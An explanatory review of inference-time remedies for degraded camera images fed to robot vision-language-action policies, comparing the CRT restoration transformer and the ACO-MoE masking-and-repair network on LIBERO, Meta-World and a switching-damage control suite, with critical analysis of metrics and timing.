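# Inference-time remedies for degraded camera input to robot policies

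## How a degraded image reaches a robot's actions, and where a remedy can act

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint positions to robot actions. Developers usually train it by imitation: people steer a robot through a task many times, and the network learns to reproduce their movements from the recorded images. Those recordings mostly show clear scenes. Images from a working robot often have blur, noise, poor light, dirt on the lens or a table full of irrelevant objects, and the policy can then fail at tasks it otherwise performs well. In *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026), the VLA policy π0.5 fell from 90% success to 2% in the most severe case tested.

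One remedy is to retrain the policy on damaged images, but this takes computation and data, and someone has to foresee the damage. Inference-time remedies act while the robot runs, without retraining. Researchers usually compare them with a frozen policy, whose weights stay fixed during deployment, running without any remedy.

Much of the evidence comes from simulation. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. The LIBERO-90 suite contains 90 short tasks, and LIBERO-Long, which many later papers call LIBERO-10, contains ten long ones.

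### One control cycle

In one task from *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a small physical arm puts a block in a drawer. One camera looks down on the table and another is mounted on the arm's wrist. At each replan, the policy uses the current camera images, the joint state and the instruction to predict an action chunk, here the next 50 movement commands. The robot executes the first 25 at 30 per second and then replans. A successful attempt takes about 20 cycles.

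While the 25 commands run, no new image influences the arm. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that, across a range of settings, policies perform better this way than when they compute a single action from each new image.

Now suppose the image blurs at the sixth replan, as the gripper descends towards the block. The arm is where it should be, and only the image is wrong. The policy still returns a full chunk, and nothing in the chunk marks the image as unusable. Say the blur shifts the planned grasp two centimetres to the left. The robot follows that plan for most of a second and closes its gripper beside the block. At the seventh replan the image is still blurred, and it now shows a situation that successful demonstrations rarely contain. The wrist camera has moved with the arm and may no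 longer show the block. The wrong action has therefore put the arm in a worse position and changed what the policy sees when it plans again.

Lee and colleagues measured the start of this sequence in isolation. They replayed uncorrupted simulated runs of SmolVLA, a compact VLA policy, and at a chosen moment gave the policy a corrupted image of the same scene. They then compared the new chunk with the unexecuted end of the previous one, since both cover the same future movement. The median gap between the two plans rose from 0.172 to 0.442 on a normalised scale, before the arm had made any wrong movements.

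The later effects are harder to isolate. On LIBERO-10, the frozen SmolVLA succeeded in 71.5% of clean episodes. Its average success rate over four kinds of blur and fog was 53.9% when the damage began three quarters of the way through the task, and 33.5% when it began a tenth of the way through. Early damage leaves more cycles in which errors can build up, but it also leaves more of the task to do, and these figures do not separate the two effects.

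This build-up is called compounding error, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces it to Pomerleau's 1988 work, which introduced imitation learning. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), there are in theory control problems where a simple imitating policy's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the dynamics are stable and the expert is smooth. The result shows only that such problems exist, so moving a block may not be one of them. The same paper found in experiments that chunking reduced compounding error.

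The next replan may not correct the mistake. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) injected a small error into an action and measured how it developed, once with the rest of the chunk replayed and once with a replan after the error. Neither consistently shrank the error, and replanning rarely turned a growing error into a clearly shrinking one. The study disturbed actions rather than images, but if replanning is unreliable there, it seems unlikely to do better when the policy's own input is blurred.

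### Corruption and distractors

Corruption is damage to the image itself, such as blur, noise, fog, missing lines or drops on the lens. A distractor is an object or background region that the camera records faithfully but that is irrelevant to the task. A remedy for corruption has to restore information the policy needs, while a remedy for distractors has to remove information it doesn't need. A deblurring network that receives a sharp picture of a cluttered table will therefore, at best, return it unchanged.

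Policies that tolerate added objects may not tolerate sensor noise. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered LIBERO tasks along seven dimensions, one at a time. Sensor noise cut the success rate of Nora, a VLA policy, from 87.9% to 17.6%, while changes to the layout of objects cut it only to 63.9%. The layout test mixes added objects with moved targets, and when Fei and colleagues separated the two, the added objects did little harm to five of the ten models. WorldVLA was one of those five, yet noise cut its success rate from 79.1% to 12.2%. These results cover only the objects added in the study, and clutter that closely resembles the target could well do more harm.

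In *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the background with a moving video in some of their simulated tasks. A version of their system that repaired the image but did not mask the background scored 57.4% lower than the full version. This gap probably overstates the benefit of masking, because they had trained the controller on images with the background already removed, so any full picture was unfamiliar to it.

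Some conditions don't fit neatly into one category. A dark room is a property of the scene, but it degrades the image much as a poor sensor would, so for choosing a remedy it belongs with corruption. An obstacle in front of the target hides information, as corruption does. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues keep the two separate because a robot can move its camera to see around an obstacle but not around a drop on the lens, which moves with the camera.

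### Four places to intervene

A remedy can restore the pixels, mask or edit them, change the model's parameters, or influence the choice among proposed actions.

Both ways of changing pixels use a front-end, a module that alters the image before the policy receives it. A restoring front-end estimates what the undamaged image looked like. It is typically a network trained beforehand on pairs of clean and damaged images, so some training takes place, though the policy itself is unchanged. The danger is that the network can invent details that were not in the scene. For example, one of the damage types that Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues tested is a black square over the centre of the frame. The image contains no information about what the square covers, so the network has to fill the gap with whatever its training makes plausible.

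A masking or editing front-end blanks or paints over image regions that look irrelevant to the task, even though the original pixels may be accurate. If it misclassifies the block as clutter, the policy receives an image of the table with no block on it.

Test-time adaptation instead updates some of the model's parameters or inputs during deployment, without labelled data from the new conditions. Nobody supplies the correct action while the robot is running, so the method has to construct a training signal from something else. Lee and colleagues use the policy's own earlier plan. A bad update can also affect later replans, because the altered parameters persist until a reset. A front-end that treats each frame separately avoids this because it carries nothing over from one frame to the next.

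The remaining option is to have the policy propose several action chunks and use a rule or a verifier (a model that scores candidate actions) to select one, leaving the image and parameters unchanged. This can help only if at least one proposal is good, but all of them come from the same damaged image. If blur shifts every proposed grasp too far left, even the best of sixteen proposals will miss. A verifier that relies on the damaged image may also misjudge the proposals.

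Any of these remedies can have a gate, a test that determines whether to apply it to the current image or episode. A gate can save time and keep the remedy from disrupting episodes in which nothing is wrong. It can also miss real damage or trigger the remedy when there is none.

### Measuring what a remedy achieves

Two quantities matter besides the success rate under corruption. Clean success is the success rate on undamaged images, and researchers should measure it with the remedy switched on, to check that the remedy does no harm when nothing is wrong. The recovered share expresses the gain as a fraction of what the corruption took away:

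recovered share = (score with remedy − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of clean episodes and 40% of corrupted ones, and a remedy raises the success rate on corrupted episodes to 75%. The remedy recovers 35 of the 50 percentage points lost to corruption, or 70%.

The remedy's value also depends on how it affects clean success. If it lowers clean success by 5 points, a robot that always runs it loses 5 points on clean episodes and gains 35 on corrupted ones. The remedy then raises overall success only if more than 5 in 40 episodes, or one in eight, are corrupted. The recovered share does not account for the loss on clean episodes.

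The recovered share is also misleading when the corruption did little damage. If the clean score is 90%, the corrupted score 88% and the score with the remedy 89%, the recovered share is 50%, but the remedy added only one success per hundred episodes. With 100 episodes per condition, the standard error of a 90% success rate is about 3 points, which is larger than the differences used to calculate the share.

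The same problem occurs in real results. When Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images of π0.5 on LIBERO-10, success fell from 90% to 87%, and with their restoration network it fell further to 79%. The formula gives about −267%, which is of little use. It is clearer to report that the noise lowered success by 3 percentage points and the remedy lowered it by another 8.

Fang and colleagues' results show a milder version of this problem. They scored a controller by its return, the total reward it collects in an episode, on eight simulated control tasks. In a task that involves spinning an object with a finger, corruption lowered the return from 543 to 483 and repair raised it to 489. Repair therefore recovered only 10% of the loss, although the repaired run kept 90% of the clean return. Across all eight tasks, they report a recovered share of 81.2%, calculated by dividing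 the total points recovered (1,344) by the total lost (1,656). A single task, in which a simulated cheetah runs, supplies 686 of the recovered points. The plain average of the eight separate shares is about 65%. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs the clean, corrupted and remedied scores alongside any recovered share to know how large the loss was.

### The time budget

The time available for a remedy depends on whether it must run once per camera frame or once per action chunk. A camera at 20 Hz delivers a frame every 50 ms. If the robot executes 25 actions from each chunk at 30 Hz, each chunk lasts about 833 ms.

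The 50 ms limit applies to a module that has to process every frame, for instance because it tracks an object through the video. Fang and colleagues' complete image pipeline took 5.5 to 9.7 ms on the robot's computer. π0.5 needed 116 ms for one prediction, more than two frame periods, so it could not have used every frame. If a policy needs an image only at each replan, the remedy has far more time.

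A slow remedy uses up more of that room when the robot executes fewer actions per chunk. Lee and colleagues timed SmolVLA on a data-centre GPU at 135 ms for a replan with the policy frozen and 559 ms for one that includes a policy update. If the arm stands still while it waits, a cycle of 25 actions at 30 Hz plus a replan takes 968 ms with the policy frozen and 1,392 ms with the update, which is 44% longer. With only eight actions per chunk, the update roughly doubles the cycle, from 402 to 826 ms.

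The robot can also keep following its old plan while the computer works, which avoids a pause but means acting on an older image. This does not always hurt performance. On LIBERO-90, Lazzati and colleagues could predict the demonstrator's current action more accurately from an image ten steps old than from the current one, and policies that acted on such delayed images did at least as well as ordinary chunked ones. But in those tasks little moves except through the robot's own actions. When the scene changes mid-task, the robot keeps following its outdated plan until the next image arrives. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that policies took an average of 2.0 to 7.5 outdated actions in that time, depending on the policy. A remedy that computes while the arm moves adds further delay.

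## Restoring the image before the policy sees it: the Corruption Restoration Transformer

The Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), which Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues published in February 2026, is the simplest kind of restoring front-end. It processes single frames, so it only has to run when the policy replans.

### How CRT learns to restore a frame

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues made their training pairs by damaging clean simulation frames in software, because a camera cannot record a clean and a damaged version of the same frame at once. The training does not use robot actions, so the same restorer can in principle serve any policy that uses the same cameras.

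CRT's generator, which produces the restored image, is a vision transformer. It cuts the input image into square patches and converts each patch into a vector called a token. Attention layers then update each token with a weighted average of information from other tokens, so the network can use intact patches elsewhere in the frame to restore a damaged one. A final layer turns the tokens back into pixels.

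CRT builds on a much smaller restorer by Verma, Kaur and Chau (2023), in *Image Reconstruction using Enhanced Vision Transformer*, and shares three modifications with it. Shifted patch tokenization makes four copies of the image, each moved by half a patch in a different direction, and stacks them on the original before cutting. Each token then also covers pixels just outside its own patch. Rotary position embedding rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their position, so the comparison depends on how far apart two patches are. Locality self-attention stops a token from attending to itself and sharpens the remaining weights. In its usual form, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

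w(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / τ) / Σ exp(q_i · k_l / τ), summed over all l ≠ i

where q and k are learned projections of the tokens and τ is a learned number that replaces the fixed value in ordinary attention. A smaller τ concentrates the weight on fewer patches.

Verma and colleagues tested these parts separately on greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. Rotary embedding helped most, raising structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images are, from 78.95% to 80.86% on noisy images and from 79.18% to 80.81% on images with blacked-out rows. Locality self-attention made no significant difference, which they thought might be because the images were small.

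CRT's generator learns by minimising a loss with three terms:

loss = 10 × L1 + 1 × structural similarity loss + 0.05 × adversarial loss

L1 is the average absolute difference between the restored and clean pixels. It keeps colours and positions right, but it penalises blur fairly lightly because a softened edge affects only a few pixels.

The structural similarity term penalises that blur more heavily. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two images, x and y, window by window:

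SSIM = [(2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

Here μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² is its variance, and σ_xy is the covariance between the two windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by a number close to zero. Identical windows score 1, so the usual loss is 1 − SSIM.

The adversarial term comes from a second network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the generator to distinguish restored frames from clean ones. The generator's loss rises when the discriminator recognizes its output as restored, so training pushes the generator toward sharp, realistic images.

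The weights make pixel accuracy dominant. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average error is 0.02, SSIM is 0.95 and the discriminator assigns the frame a 50% probability of being real. With the binary cross-entropy that Verma and colleagues used for their discriminator, the adversarial loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. After weighting, the pixel term is 0.20, the SSIM term 0.05 and the adversarial term 0.035. Verma and colleagues found that adding a discriminator improved SSIM by at most 0.3 percentage points.

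None of the loss terms depends on what the robot does with the image, so the loss penalises an error on the gripper as much as an equally large error on the wall behind it. Li, Xiao and colleagues, in *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*, call restoration the obvious fix for corrupted input to vision-language models, but object that restorers optimise pixels. Fang and colleagues address the same problem by weighting restoration towards what the task needs.

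### The tests and their results

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues tested CRT with two frozen policies, π0.5 and SmolVLA, which have 4.14 billion and 0.45 billion parameters respectively, according to *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The tasks came from LIBERO-10 and from Meta-World, another simulated benchmark, whose MT50 set contains 50 robot-arm tasks. They applied five kinds of corruption one at a time, including Gaussian noise, missing horizontal lines, water drops and a black square in the centre of the frame, and measured success under each without CRT and then with it.

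They trained one restorer per benchmark on a single successful trajectory per task, which means ten trajectories for LIBERO-10. According to a copy of its documentation on Mintlify, LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library, ends LIBERO-10 episodes after 520 steps by default. Under that limit, ten trajectories recorded by two cameras contain at most 10,400 distinct clean images. Software can corrupt each image in many ways, but this adds no new scenes.

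| Policy and benchmark | Images | Without CRT | With CRT | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | Clean | 90% | 89% | −1 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 50% missing lines | 2% | 87% | +85 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | Water drops | 68% | 87% | +19 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | Gaussian noise | 87% | 79% | −8 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | Clean | 43% | 33% | −10 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | Gaussian noise | 13% | 4% | −9 |
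| SmolVLA, Meta-World | Clean | 58% | 47% | −11 |
| SmolVLA, Meta-World | 50% missing lines | 20.6% | 32.2% | +11.6 |

CRT's best result is with half the lines missing, where π0.5 alone is close to useless and CRT restores 97% of the performance it lost. For water drops, it restores 86%. Running CRT on clean images lowers π0.5's score by only one point, so if missing lines were the only fault, running it all the time would improve average performance once slightly more than one episode in a hundred was affected.

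Missing lines are also a favourable case for restoration because most of the information survives. If each row goes missing independently with a probability of one half, three quarters of the missing rows still have an intact row directly above or below them, so a network can reconstruct most of the image from nearby rows. π0.5 probably failed because the striped image was unlike anything in its training data, and a restorer is well suited to that problem.

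CRT made π0.5 worse under Gaussian noise, leaving it 11 points below its clean score, yet Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues list this result as a recovery, alongside the one for water drops. Their conclusion that CRT brings π0.5 to within 1–3% of its clean score even under heavy corruption holds for missing lines and water drops but not for Gaussian noise.

Some of the 8-point loss could be chance. The LeRobot documentation recommends ten episodes per task and warns that success rates can vary by a few percent between random seeds. If the CRT tests followed that protocol, each LIBERO-10 score comes from 100 episodes, and the difference between 87% and 79% has a standard error of about 5 points. However, Fang and colleagues also measured slightly worse results with their own restorer. They passed degraded and restored frames through π0.5 and compared the predicted joint movements with a human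 demonstration. Restoration raised the average error by 0.10° for Gaussian noise and 0.07° for low light. Both increases are far below the 0.65° by which the policy's predictions vary between random samples on a clean frame, so they are better read as no benefit than as harm.

A likely cause is over-smoothing. Verma and colleagues noticed that their restorer smoothed away real details along with the noise because it could not fully separate the two. π0.5 can evidently work with a noisy image of a block's edge, but it may do worse with a clean image in which the edge is slightly wrong.

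### Why the smaller policy suffers

SmolVLA loses 10 or 11 points on clean images, roughly a fifth of its successes. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues think this is because even a good reconstruction differs subtly from a camera image, and a small model lacks the capacity to handle the difference.

One part of this explanation has good support. Both policies used the same restorer on LIBERO-10, so the difference between losing 1 point and losing 10 must come mainly from the policies. SmolVLA is also much more sensitive to noise without a restorer, losing 30 of its 43 points while π0.5 loses 3 of its 90.

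Subtle shifts cannot explain everything, though. SmolVLA succeeds in 33% of episodes with restored clean images but only 4% with restored noisy ones. If CRT altered every frame in the same slight way, the two scores would be similar. The restored noisy frames must contain larger errors, either noise that CRT failed to remove or detail that it removed by mistake. The gap is smaller for π0.5, which succeeds in 89% of episodes with restored clean images and 79% with restored noisy ones.

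The effect of size is also hard to isolate with only two policies, which differ in architecture and training as well. The SmolVLA in these tests was also a weak policy. It completed 43% of clean LIBERO-10 episodes, against 71.5% for the SmolVLA that Lee and colleagues used, and a policy that barely manages a task has little margin for any change in its input. Some evidence suggests that size is not the decisive factor. *StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the fragility of VLA policies to the projector, the layer that passes image features to the language model. With a projector designed to filter out irrelevant visual variation, a policy with a backbone 14 times smaller was about as robust as policies with 7 billion parameters. That test used corrupted images, so it doesn't settle how a small policy would handle restored ones. A direct test would train one architecture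 at several sizes to similar success on clean images, then give every version the same restored frames.

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues overstate their results when they write that gains under corruption significantly outweigh the clean-image loss. On Meta-World, CRT raises SmolVLA's score by 11.6 points when images have missing lines and lowers it by 11 points when they are clean. Running CRT all the time therefore helps only if at least 49% of episodes have missing lines and the rest are clean. For the black square, where the gain is 7.6 points, at least 59% of episodes must have the fault. On LIBERO-10, SmolVLA does worse with CRT both on clean images and under noise, so no mixture of those two conditions would justify using it.

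They suggest switching restoration on only when a detector finds damage, and Zhang and colleagues have since tested such a gate with a different restorer. A gate would protect clean episodes, but it wouldn't fix the noise result, because correctly detecting noise would switch on restoration that makes things worse.

### Filling in what the camera did not record

The black square is harder to fill in than missing lines because pixels in its middle may be far from any recorded pixel. The rest of the frame still gives some clues. If half a bowl sticks out from under the square, its curve indicates where the other half lies, and a visible forearm limits where the gripper can be. If the square covers an object completely, the frame may contain no clue to it.

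Suppose a block lies under the square, equally likely to be in any of four places that do not overlap. Each pixel then has at least a three in four chance of being the colour of the table, so the guess that minimises the expected absolute error, the median, is the table colour at every pixel. L1 alone would therefore train the network to draw an empty table. The adversarial term discourages this, because the discriminator was trained on clean frames that contain a block and may classify an empty table as restored. The generator can avoid that by drawing a sharp block in one of the four places, but the block will be in the wrong place three times out of four.

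Either picture could mislead the policy more than the black square did, because an invented patch of table blends in with the real table around it. A second camera may show the block, but a restorer that handles each view separately cannot use that view, so the policy would receive one view with the block and another without it.

CRT could guess missing parts of the image from its training more successfully in the tests than it could on a working robot. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues trained it on the same tasks and simulated scenes they later tested it on. A robot that has to put a particular bowl in a particular drawer sees almost the same table in every episode, so a network that has memorised the table can fill in much of the centre of the image correctly. The 7.6-point gain under the black square may partly reflect this memorisation. CRT had also seen the types of corruption used in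 the tests, so the results don't show how it would handle a fault absent from training, such as fog or motion blur.

Moving the hidden object to a position absent from the training frames would show whether the restorer is inferring or remembering. The altered layouts in LIBERO-Plus could be used for this, with the square covering the moved object. A restorer that uses the surrounding pixels should still help, while one that has memorised the training layouts would paint the object in its old position. Outside researchers would need another source for the training conditions, because the model card for AIRLab-POLIMI's *CRT_LIBERO* on Hugging Face contains only a licence.

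### What restoration costs in time

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues report that CRT takes 10 to 50 ms and about 1 GB of graphics memory. They call this negligible beside policies such as SmolVLA and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5), which they say need hundreds of milliseconds. That estimate is roughly right for SmolVLA, which took 208 ms on an H100, a data-centre GPU, in *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (Waseem and Hassan, 2026) and 206 ms in *Same Path, Less Time* (2026). The π0 models are faster. *π0* (2024) reports 73 ms for π0 on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. For π0.5, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports 76 ms with five refinement steps per chunk, Waseem and Hassan report 112 ms with ten, and *Same Path, Less Time* reports 150 ms. The hardware and settings differ, but at 50 ms CRT would add between a third and two thirds to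 the time π0.5 needs.

In Waseem and Hassan's setup, the robot executes 20 actions per second and requests the next chunk from π0.5 when four actions remain, so the chunk must arrive within 200 ms. The policy takes 112 ms, which leaves 88 ms for any processing that must finish before it starts. That is enough for one 50 ms pass of CRT. With two cameras, however, if each image takes 50 ms and the images are restored one after the other, restoration takes 100 ms and the robot runs out of actions before the new chunk arrives. Processing both images together might avoid this. SmolVLA has a budget of 1,200 ms because it predicts longer chunks, so CRT would fit easily, but SmolVLA benefits less from CRT than π0.5 does.

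A late chunk need not cause failures if the execution method allows for delay. Black and colleagues let π0.5 compute its next chunk while the current one runs, and make the new chunk agree with the actions that the robot will execute in the meantime. They tested this on a real two-armed robot with 100 and 200 ms of added delay, running ten trials per task and method. Throughput, a measure combining progress and speed, did not fall as delay increased, whereas it fell steadily when the robot stopped to wait for each chunk. This suggests that a robot can tolerate 50 ms for restoration, at least in tasks where little changes while it is computing.

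The restorer's share of the total time will grow as developers speed up the policies. On a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer built for robots, Xu and colleagues made π0.5 7.2 times faster through compilation, a specialised software backend and lower numerical precision. When they optimised another policy, GR00T N1.7, preparing its inputs on the main processor rose from 12% to 39% of the total time, because they had shortened the other steps more. A restorer's share would rise in the same way if nobody optimised it alongside the policy.

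## Restoring what the task needs: ACO-MoE in simulation and on a robot arm

CRT treats every part of the image alike, whereas Fang and colleagues designed ACO-MoE (Agent-Centric Observations with Mixture-of-Experts) to concentrate on the robot and the objects it handles. The simulation version repairs each frame and then masks out whatever looks irrelevant to the task, while the version for a real robot arm returns the full repaired frame. Much of the gain in simulation comes from the mask, so results from the simulation version are weak evidence of how the robot version will perform, and vice versa.

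### How the network repairs a frame

ACO-MoE processes each frame independently. A shared convolutional encoder shrinks the image in four steps to a small grid of features. The decoders that rebuild the image also receive the encoder's intermediate results, which helps them keep edges in the right place.

A small network called the router averages the feature grid over the whole image and computes a weight for each of several repair experts. Each expert is a pair of decoders, one for colour and one for the mask. At run time, only the expert with the largest weight runs. For most of training, all the experts run and the network blends their outputs using these weights, so the router learns from the quality of the blended image. The router gets no label for the kind of damage in a frame, and no expert is assigned to a particular kind. The simulation version has nine experts for seven kinds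 of damage, and the robot version has seven experts.

The chosen expert does not draw a new picture. It predicts a correction Δ for every pixel and colour channel and adds it to the damaged value:

repaired value = clip(x + tanh(Δ)), where x runs from −1 (black) to 1 (full brightness)

The tanh function limits each correction to between −1 and 1, so it can move a pixel value by at most half the scale. This matters in dark scenes. If the light drops to a fifth of normal, a white pixel arrives at −0.6, and the largest correction raises it only to 0.4, or 70% of full brightness. On an undamaged frame, the expert only has to predict zero, whereas CRT has to redraw the whole frame.

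In the simulation version, the expert also estimates the probability m that each pixel belongs to the foreground, meaning the robot and the objects that matter for its task:

output value = m × repaired value + (1 − m) × (−1)

A pixel on the robot's leg with m = 0.98 keeps its repaired colour almost exactly. A background pixel with m = 0.02 turns almost black, along with any rain or noise on it. A target object that the mask missed would also turn almost black.

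Training the mask requires a correct label for every clean frame, and Fang and colleagues generated these labels automatically. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model, the task's name and three clean frames, and it proposed short descriptions of what to keep, such as "orange stick figure" for a running robot. SAM 3.1, a segmentation model, marked the matching regions. Claude then checked the marked images and revised its descriptions where necessary, and SAM labelled the remaining frames. Neither model runs at deployment.

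The loss has three equally weighted terms: the L1 difference between the repaired frame and the clean one, the classification error of the mask, and the L1 difference between the masked output and a masked clean frame. The third term is zero where both backgrounds are black, so it measures repair errors almost only on the foreground.

The simulated controllers learned from masked frames, so this version can't be expected to give the same results when placed in front of an existing policy. The main controller is DreamerV3, which learns a predictive model of its environment from images and trains its actions inside that model. It averaged 769 on clean masked frames, and a second DreamerV3, trained and tested on full scenes, averaged 767. Some individual tasks differed much more. Masking lowered the running cheetah's return from 848 to 749 and raised the return on a finger-turning task from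 793 to 929.

### Damage that changes within an episode

Fang and colleagues also built the test suite, the Visual Degraded Control Suite. It uses eight simulated control tasks and applies one of seven kinds of damage to each frame: rain, snow, haze, motion blur, Gaussian noise, low light or JPEG compression. After every policy step, the kind of damage stays the same with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches at random to one of the other six. A stretch of one kind therefore lasts five steps on average, and an episode of 500 policy steps contains about a hundred stretches. The strength of the damage also drifts within 10% of a set value for each kind. Every method is tested on the same sequence, and none receives a label for the current kind of damage.

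The frozen DreamerV3 averaged 769 on clean frames, 562 on corrupted ones and 730 when ACO-MoE repaired the corrupted ones first, which is the recovered share of 81.2% discussed earlier. Recovery was weak on finger spin, at 10%. That is a gain of only 6 points, which could easily be chance because the standard deviation of the repaired score was 102. DreamerV3 is mediocre at finger spin even with clean images, scoring 543. DrQ-v2, a different controller, scored 912 on clean frames and 861 on repaired ones, so the repaired frames must contain most of what the task requires. The bad result probably has more to do with DreamerV3 than with the repair.

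There is also a theoretical argument for repairing the image before it reaches a controller like DreamerV3, which learns its internal state partly by reconstructing its own input. Let Z be that internal state, X the frame, K the kind of damage and S the true state of the task. With N kinds of damage, all equally likely, Fang and colleagues prove that

I(Z; K | S) ≥ I(X; K | S) − [ε log₂ N + h(ε)]

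The left side is the information that the internal state holds about the damage, ε is an upper limit on how often the reconstruction differs from the frame, and h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability ε. For seven kinds of damage and ε = 0.01, the bracket is 0.11 bits, while identifying the damage takes 2.81 bits. A state that can reproduce its input almost perfectly must therefore also encode the weather, which is no use for control. However, a reconstruction counts as equal to the frame only if all 21,168 colour values in an 84 × 84 image match exactly. A real network would almost never achieve this, so its ε would exceed one half, the largest value the proof allows. The bound therefore illustrates the concern but does not measure it for DreamerV3.

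The same controller also ran with one kind of damage fixed for the whole episode, to test whether switching is harder than constant damage. The comparison included a rival method, FTR, from *Focus-Then-Reuse* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which was designed for scenes with visual distractions. FTR divides the image into objects, selects the ones that matter and passes only these to a policy already trained on the task. It learns which objects to select from a vision-language model's prior knowledge and from feedback in the environment. At test time, FTR trains the selection for another 200,000 steps in the new conditions, so it combines masking with test-time adaptation. It does not repair the pixels of the objects it keeps.

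| Damage | DreamerV3, no repair | DreamerV3 with ACO-MoE | Recovered share | FTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 613 | 752 | 89% | 516 |
| Haze | 610 | 737 | 80% | 451 |
| Snow | 567 | 753 | 92% | 463 |
| Motion blur | 557 | 569 | 6% | 65 |
| Gaussian noise | 592 | 750 | 89% | 572 |
| Low light | 578 | 737 | 83% | 225 |
| JPEG | 639 | 733 | 72% | 429 |
| Average, fixed damage | 594 | 719 | 71% | 376 |
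| Average, switching damage | 562 | 730 | 81% | 316 |

ACO-MoE repairs six of the seven kinds of degradation well but does almost nothing for motion blur. At the strength the suite uses, the blur smears each point over roughly a fifth of the image's width. The simulated robots' limbs are only a few pixels thick in an image 84 pixels wide, so the blur may leave too little of them to recover.

Switching lowered FTR's score by 60 points, or 16%. (The seven separate FTR scores average 389, which would make the loss 19%.) DreamerV3 without repair lost 5%, and ACO-MoE gained slightly. FTR probably does worse under switching because it segments the image only once every 20 steps and tracks the objects in between. Under the suite's rules, the damage changes about four times in that interval. The adapted selection also has to suit seven conditions at once. ACO-MoE processes each frame independently,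 so switching doesn't hurt it. Its slight gain may come from DreamerV3's memory, which can compensate for five blurred steps more easily than for a whole blurred episode.

The gap between 316 for FTR and 730 for ACO-MoE partly reflects FTR's use of its own controller. FTR also does badly under blur and low light, even when the damage never changes. It comes closer on a benchmark that replaces only the background with a moving video, the kind of problem it was made for, averaging 762 against 797 for ACO-MoE.

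### Which parts of the design matter

Fang and colleagues removed parts of ACO-MoE one at a time. On the switching suite, replacing the experts with a single network of the same size lowered returns by 6% to 16% on every task. Training without the mask loss lowered returns by 27% to 84% on seven of the eight tasks. Training without the colour-repair loss did less harm, so the mask contributes more than the repair.

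With video backgrounds, the single network lost 11.1% and the version without the colour-repair loss lost 10.5%, compared with 57.4% for the version without the mask loss. This is roughly what one would expect, since the robot's own pixels are undamaged and there is little to repair. On two walking-robot tasks, the version without the repair loss scored slightly higher than the full system.

In a test with altered colours, returns without the mask loss were 52.3% below the full system's, while returns without any restoration were only 16.2% below. Repairing the images without masking them was therefore worse than leaving them alone, at least for a controller that had learned from masked images.

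The smaller differences in these tests are less reliable. The full system scored 787 on the colour-altered cheetah task in the main comparison but 613, or 22% less, on the same task in the ablation. The 0.8% advantage of several experts over one in the colour test is therefore too small to be meaningful. The 6% to 16% advantage on the switching suite is more convincing because it appears on all eight tasks.

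### Cleaner pixels and the model downstream

Li and colleagues also tested their objection to restorers that optimise pixels. On vision-language benchmarks, putting a separate restoration network in front of the model lowered its scores and raised the time per image to nearly a second, about five times what the model needs alone. They then trained the model's visual layers to bring the features of a damaged image numerically closer to those of the clean one, which succeeded but made the answers worse. Their explanation is that the corrected features had left the range on which the rest of the model had learned to reason.

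Evidence from other vision-language models is mixed. *Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* used denoisers that minimise squared pixel error, and tested five models on damaged images with garbled questions. The best setup included the image denoiser for two models and cleaned up only the text for the other three. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the image denoiser improved accuracy under rain but greatly reduced it under elastic distortion. These models answer questions, though, while a robot has to locate an edge to within a centimetre or so.

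The most direct test for control compares ACO-MoE with general-purpose restorers. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four published restorers on the image pairs used to train ACO-MoE and placed each in front of the same frozen DreamerV3. The best of the four, AdaIR, averaged 546.6, while ACO-MoE averaged 759.9.

Seven of the eight tasks also appear in the main experiment, so the restorers can be compared with no repair. On those seven, DreamerV3's average return was 544 with the corrupted frames and 484 with frames restored by AdaIR. The other three restorers averaged between 325 and 488, so all four did worse than no repair. AdaIR raised returns substantially on two tasks, from 13 to 386 on the cheetah task and from 558 to 834 on the finger-turning task. It lowered them on the other five, including a drop from 802 to 421 on pole balancing.

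This result supports the objection less than it appears to, because the controller had learned from foregrounds on black and the restorers returned full frames. Even a perfect restorer would have supplied a clean picture with the floor and sky still in it, which this controller had never seen. Fang and colleagues do not report how the controller scores on such pictures. If it scores about 550, AdaIR was already close to the best that any full-frame restorer could do.

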